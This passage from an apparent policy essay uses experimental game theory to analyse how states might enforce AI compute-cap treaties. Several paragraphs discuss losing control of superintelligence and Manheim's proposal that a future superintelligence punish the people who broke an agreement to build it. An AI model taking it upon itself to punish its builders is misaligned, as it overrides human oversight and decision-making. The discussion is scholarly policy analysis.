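People seem to understand this without the algebra. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers play a repeated game of this kind for money. In the main version, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when it had changed their own move but not when it had changed their partner's, so they couldn't tell a mistake from a betrayal. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, players still cooperated in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds that followed a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in games without errors. Many waited for two defections before punishing, and the strategies that earned most were similarly patient. When cooperation was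 worth too little, the best strategy was never to cooperate.

A's problem with B is harder than the one in these games, because A's misreading isn't random. If B sincerely believes that generating data doesn't count as training, it will generate data for the next model too, so A will see a second overrun even if it forgives the first. Patience gives the two governments time to agree on a definition of training, but they still have to agree on one.

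### Experiments with costly punishment

In tit for tat, a player can punish only by no longer cooperating. An embargo is closer to a fine that A pays to impose while still observing the cap. Economists have studied this kind of punishment since the 1990s, mostly with students as subjects.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round to keep or put into a common pot. Each unit in the pot paid 0.4 to every member, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor. In some rounds, players could also pay 1 unit to take 3 away from another player. Players never met the same people again, so they could not profit from changing someone's behavior, but they still punished each other. In the last round with punishment, more than three quarters of players contributed at least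 15 units, while in the last round without it, about three quarters contributed 5 or less.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities and found that punishment didn't always help. With punishment, players contributed an average of 18 units in Boston but less than 6 in Athens. In some places, many players punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. This was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and similar cheating. B would likewise see A's embargo as a penalty on a state that had kept its promise.

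In another study in 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis let players punish those who had fined them. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions fell sharply, and groups earned less than groups that had no means of punishment. This version resembles an embargo more closely than the version without retaliation, because B could retaliate by withholding materials or closing its markets.

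Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, gave players unreliable information about each other's contributions. The information was accurate 90 per cent of the time in some groups and only half the time in others. Players punished readily even when it was poor. With more than slight uncertainty, punishment no longer secured high contributions, and it left groups poorer than if nobody had been able to punish. Governments that impose sanctions on weak evidence to avoid looking passive risk a similar result.

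It also seems to matter who does the punishing. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) ran a contribution game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. In each group, one monitor could fine the others. Some groups elected the monitor, while in others the researchers picked one at random. The farmers contributed more under an elected monitor, even though both kinds had the same powers. The study didn't test a monitor that appoints itself in a dispute to which it is a party, as A would.

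*Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) also found that punishment among equals failed to overcome free riding, but that groups could sustain cooperation if members could voluntarily transfer their power to punish. Cooperators who didn't want to punish gave that power to those who did. *Punishment*, a 2019 review of the research, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee, and not when they profited from the fines. A government whose chipmakers or treasury gains from an embargo would similarly have trouble persuading others that it was defending the treaty.

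Voluntary authority has limits. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) grouped together people who had been uncooperative in an earlier game. These groups contributed a lot when the experimenters imposed fixed rules with strong penalties, but cooperation failed when the groups could vote on the rules. States write their own rules, so the governments that most need a strong enforcer may be the least likely to create one.

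### Do the results apply to states?

An angry student in these games can fine someone in seconds, but a government has to persuade ministers, companies and often a parliament before it can impose sanctions. Students tend to punish too readily, while the record of whaling certifications suggests that governments often punish too little. The players are also anonymous and equally strong, unlike the United States and China.

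Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, tested what happens when punishing costs some players less than others. Groups tacitly left punishment to the strongest member, even when that member lost money by doing it. Many sanctions plausibly come about this way. This reliance on the strongest bothered Chayes and Chayes, who wrote, in a passage quoted by Downs and colleagues, that only major powers can impose unilateral sanctions and that the legitimacy of such sanctions is therefore "deeply suspect".

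Leaders also represent people who may want them to be tougher than they would be on their own behalf. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski and colleagues had groups elect representatives to a game modelled on climate negotiations. Voters preferred selfish representatives, who held out and made the fairer players cover the shortfall. The groups still reached their target often enough for everyone to gain. But if both sides of an AI dispute chose such representatives, there might be no fair player to give way.

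I put little weight on the size of laboratory effects. The findings on retaliation and acceptance carry over better, because states behave in similar ways. China answered American chip controls with controls of its own. The UN Secretariat did not act on the 2020 Iran snapback, which few governments supported, but it did act on the 2025 one, which had more support. The sanctions were largely the same both times, as with the two kinds of monitor in Uganda, though the governments invoking them had a better legal claim in 2025.

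### Would states that understand the danger need enforcement?

All these games assume that players gain by cheating if nobody punishes them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this is not true of superintelligence. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they assume that the first country to build it could dominate all the others, so its rivals might go to war to stop the project. The builders might also lose control of a system capable of defeating a superpower, and even if they kept control, a few people could use it to seize power at home. A government that understood these risks would want nobody to build superintelligence, and would race only because it feared that another country was racing.

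Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and holding back as a *trust dilemma*. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, but only this order fits their argument.) If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better whenever *q* is greater than one ninth (about 11 per cent). From this they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would need little enforcement.

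But the result depends heavily on how much leaders value racing while the other side holds back. If they put that value at 9 instead of 2, they need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other side will hold back. If they put it at 10 or more, no amount of trust is enough, and cheating pays again. Katzke and Futerman themselves mention that a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project in 2024, so at least some officials evidently don't see a race as self-defeating.

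Their argument also includes deterrence, though not through a treaty clause. They suggest that fear of war between the great powers may be "enforcement enough". That fear would deter an all-out superintelligence project much better than B's overrun, because nobody is likely to start a war over a somewhat oversized model, and B's leaders would know that when they decided whether to build it.

### Penalties larger than the gain

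Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, thinks the temptation to break an AI agreement will be enormous. He proposes a widely endorsed public principle that anyone who breaks such an agreement should lose more than they gained. Unusually, he expects the future superintelligence to enforce it. The superintelligence would probably learn of the principle from its training data, and if it shared human ideas of fairness, it could punish the people who had broken the agreement to build it, or refuse to reward them. If it didn't care about their betrayal, they would have been foolish to trust it.

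The proposal avoids several of A's difficulties. No government has to lose chip sales or persuade C to join, and a government can't easily buy off an enforcer that doesn't exist yet. Manheim hopes only to shift incentives "at least marginally", and he leaves the rules for states and companies to negotiate.

Still, the threat is hard to believe. A government planning to cheat may expect its engineers to build an AI that obeys it. Manheim calls this self-defeating, but the government might disagree. If it sees only a 20 per cent chance that the AI will turn on it, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain to deter it. The AI would also have to decide who broke the agreement. In B's case that means deciding what "training" includes, and B might never have agreed to let an AI decide that.

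Large penalties also make wrong verdicts more harmful. The experimental evidence on the size of penalties is mixed. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, found that potential violators responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its severity. Sousa (2010) found that sanctions failed to promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. But Ambrus and Greiner (2012) found that when players sometimes received false information, moderate punishment lowered a group's earnings, and that earnings recovered when the punishment was very severe. None of these studies could test anything like the loss of a country's AI industry. Still, they suggest that A would gain more by making a response predictable than by doubling its size.

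### Joining and disclosing

A harsh penalty can protect an agreement only if states accept the agreement first. Finke expects states to be less willing to join a treaty that limits AI if an expert council could override their own judgement of the risks. He also thinks a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. Harsh penalties probably have the same effects, particularly when a rival decides on them. Downs and colleagues say leaders deliberately keep penalties in trade agreements low because they expect to want to cheat occasionally. One remedy they suggest is to admit only states that can keep demanding commitments, but a compute cap without the United States or China would achieve little.

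Some evidence suggests that this reluctance can fade. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, players chose before each round whether to join a group that allowed rewards and fines or one that did not. About a third chose the group with rewards and fines at the start, and nearly everyone had joined it by the end, because its members earned more. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The result held fully in five laboratories and more weakly in the other two. But these players could watch both groups and switch at no cost. Governments would have to commit before seeing whether the penalties worked, which is a reason to start with a short trial period or an easy way to withdraw.

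After states join an agreement, penalties may lead them to reveal less. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. Sanctions give a government another reason to keep inspectors away, since their findings may be used to justify an embargo. B reported both of its figures openly. If A responds with an embargo, B may generate its next batch of data on rented computers abroad and leave it out of its report.

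A can reduce the temptation to hide an overrun by penalising reported overruns less. Suppose monitors discover 60 per cent of hidden overruns. B then does better to report one only if the penalty for a reported overrun is less than 60 per cent of the penalty for a hidden one. If A would stop chip sales for ten months over a hidden overrun, it should stop them for less than six months over a reported one. But if the penalty for reported overruns is too light, B will exceed the cap whenever it likes and report it afterwards. And if B thinks it did nothing wrong, even the lighter penalty will look to B like punishment for being honest.
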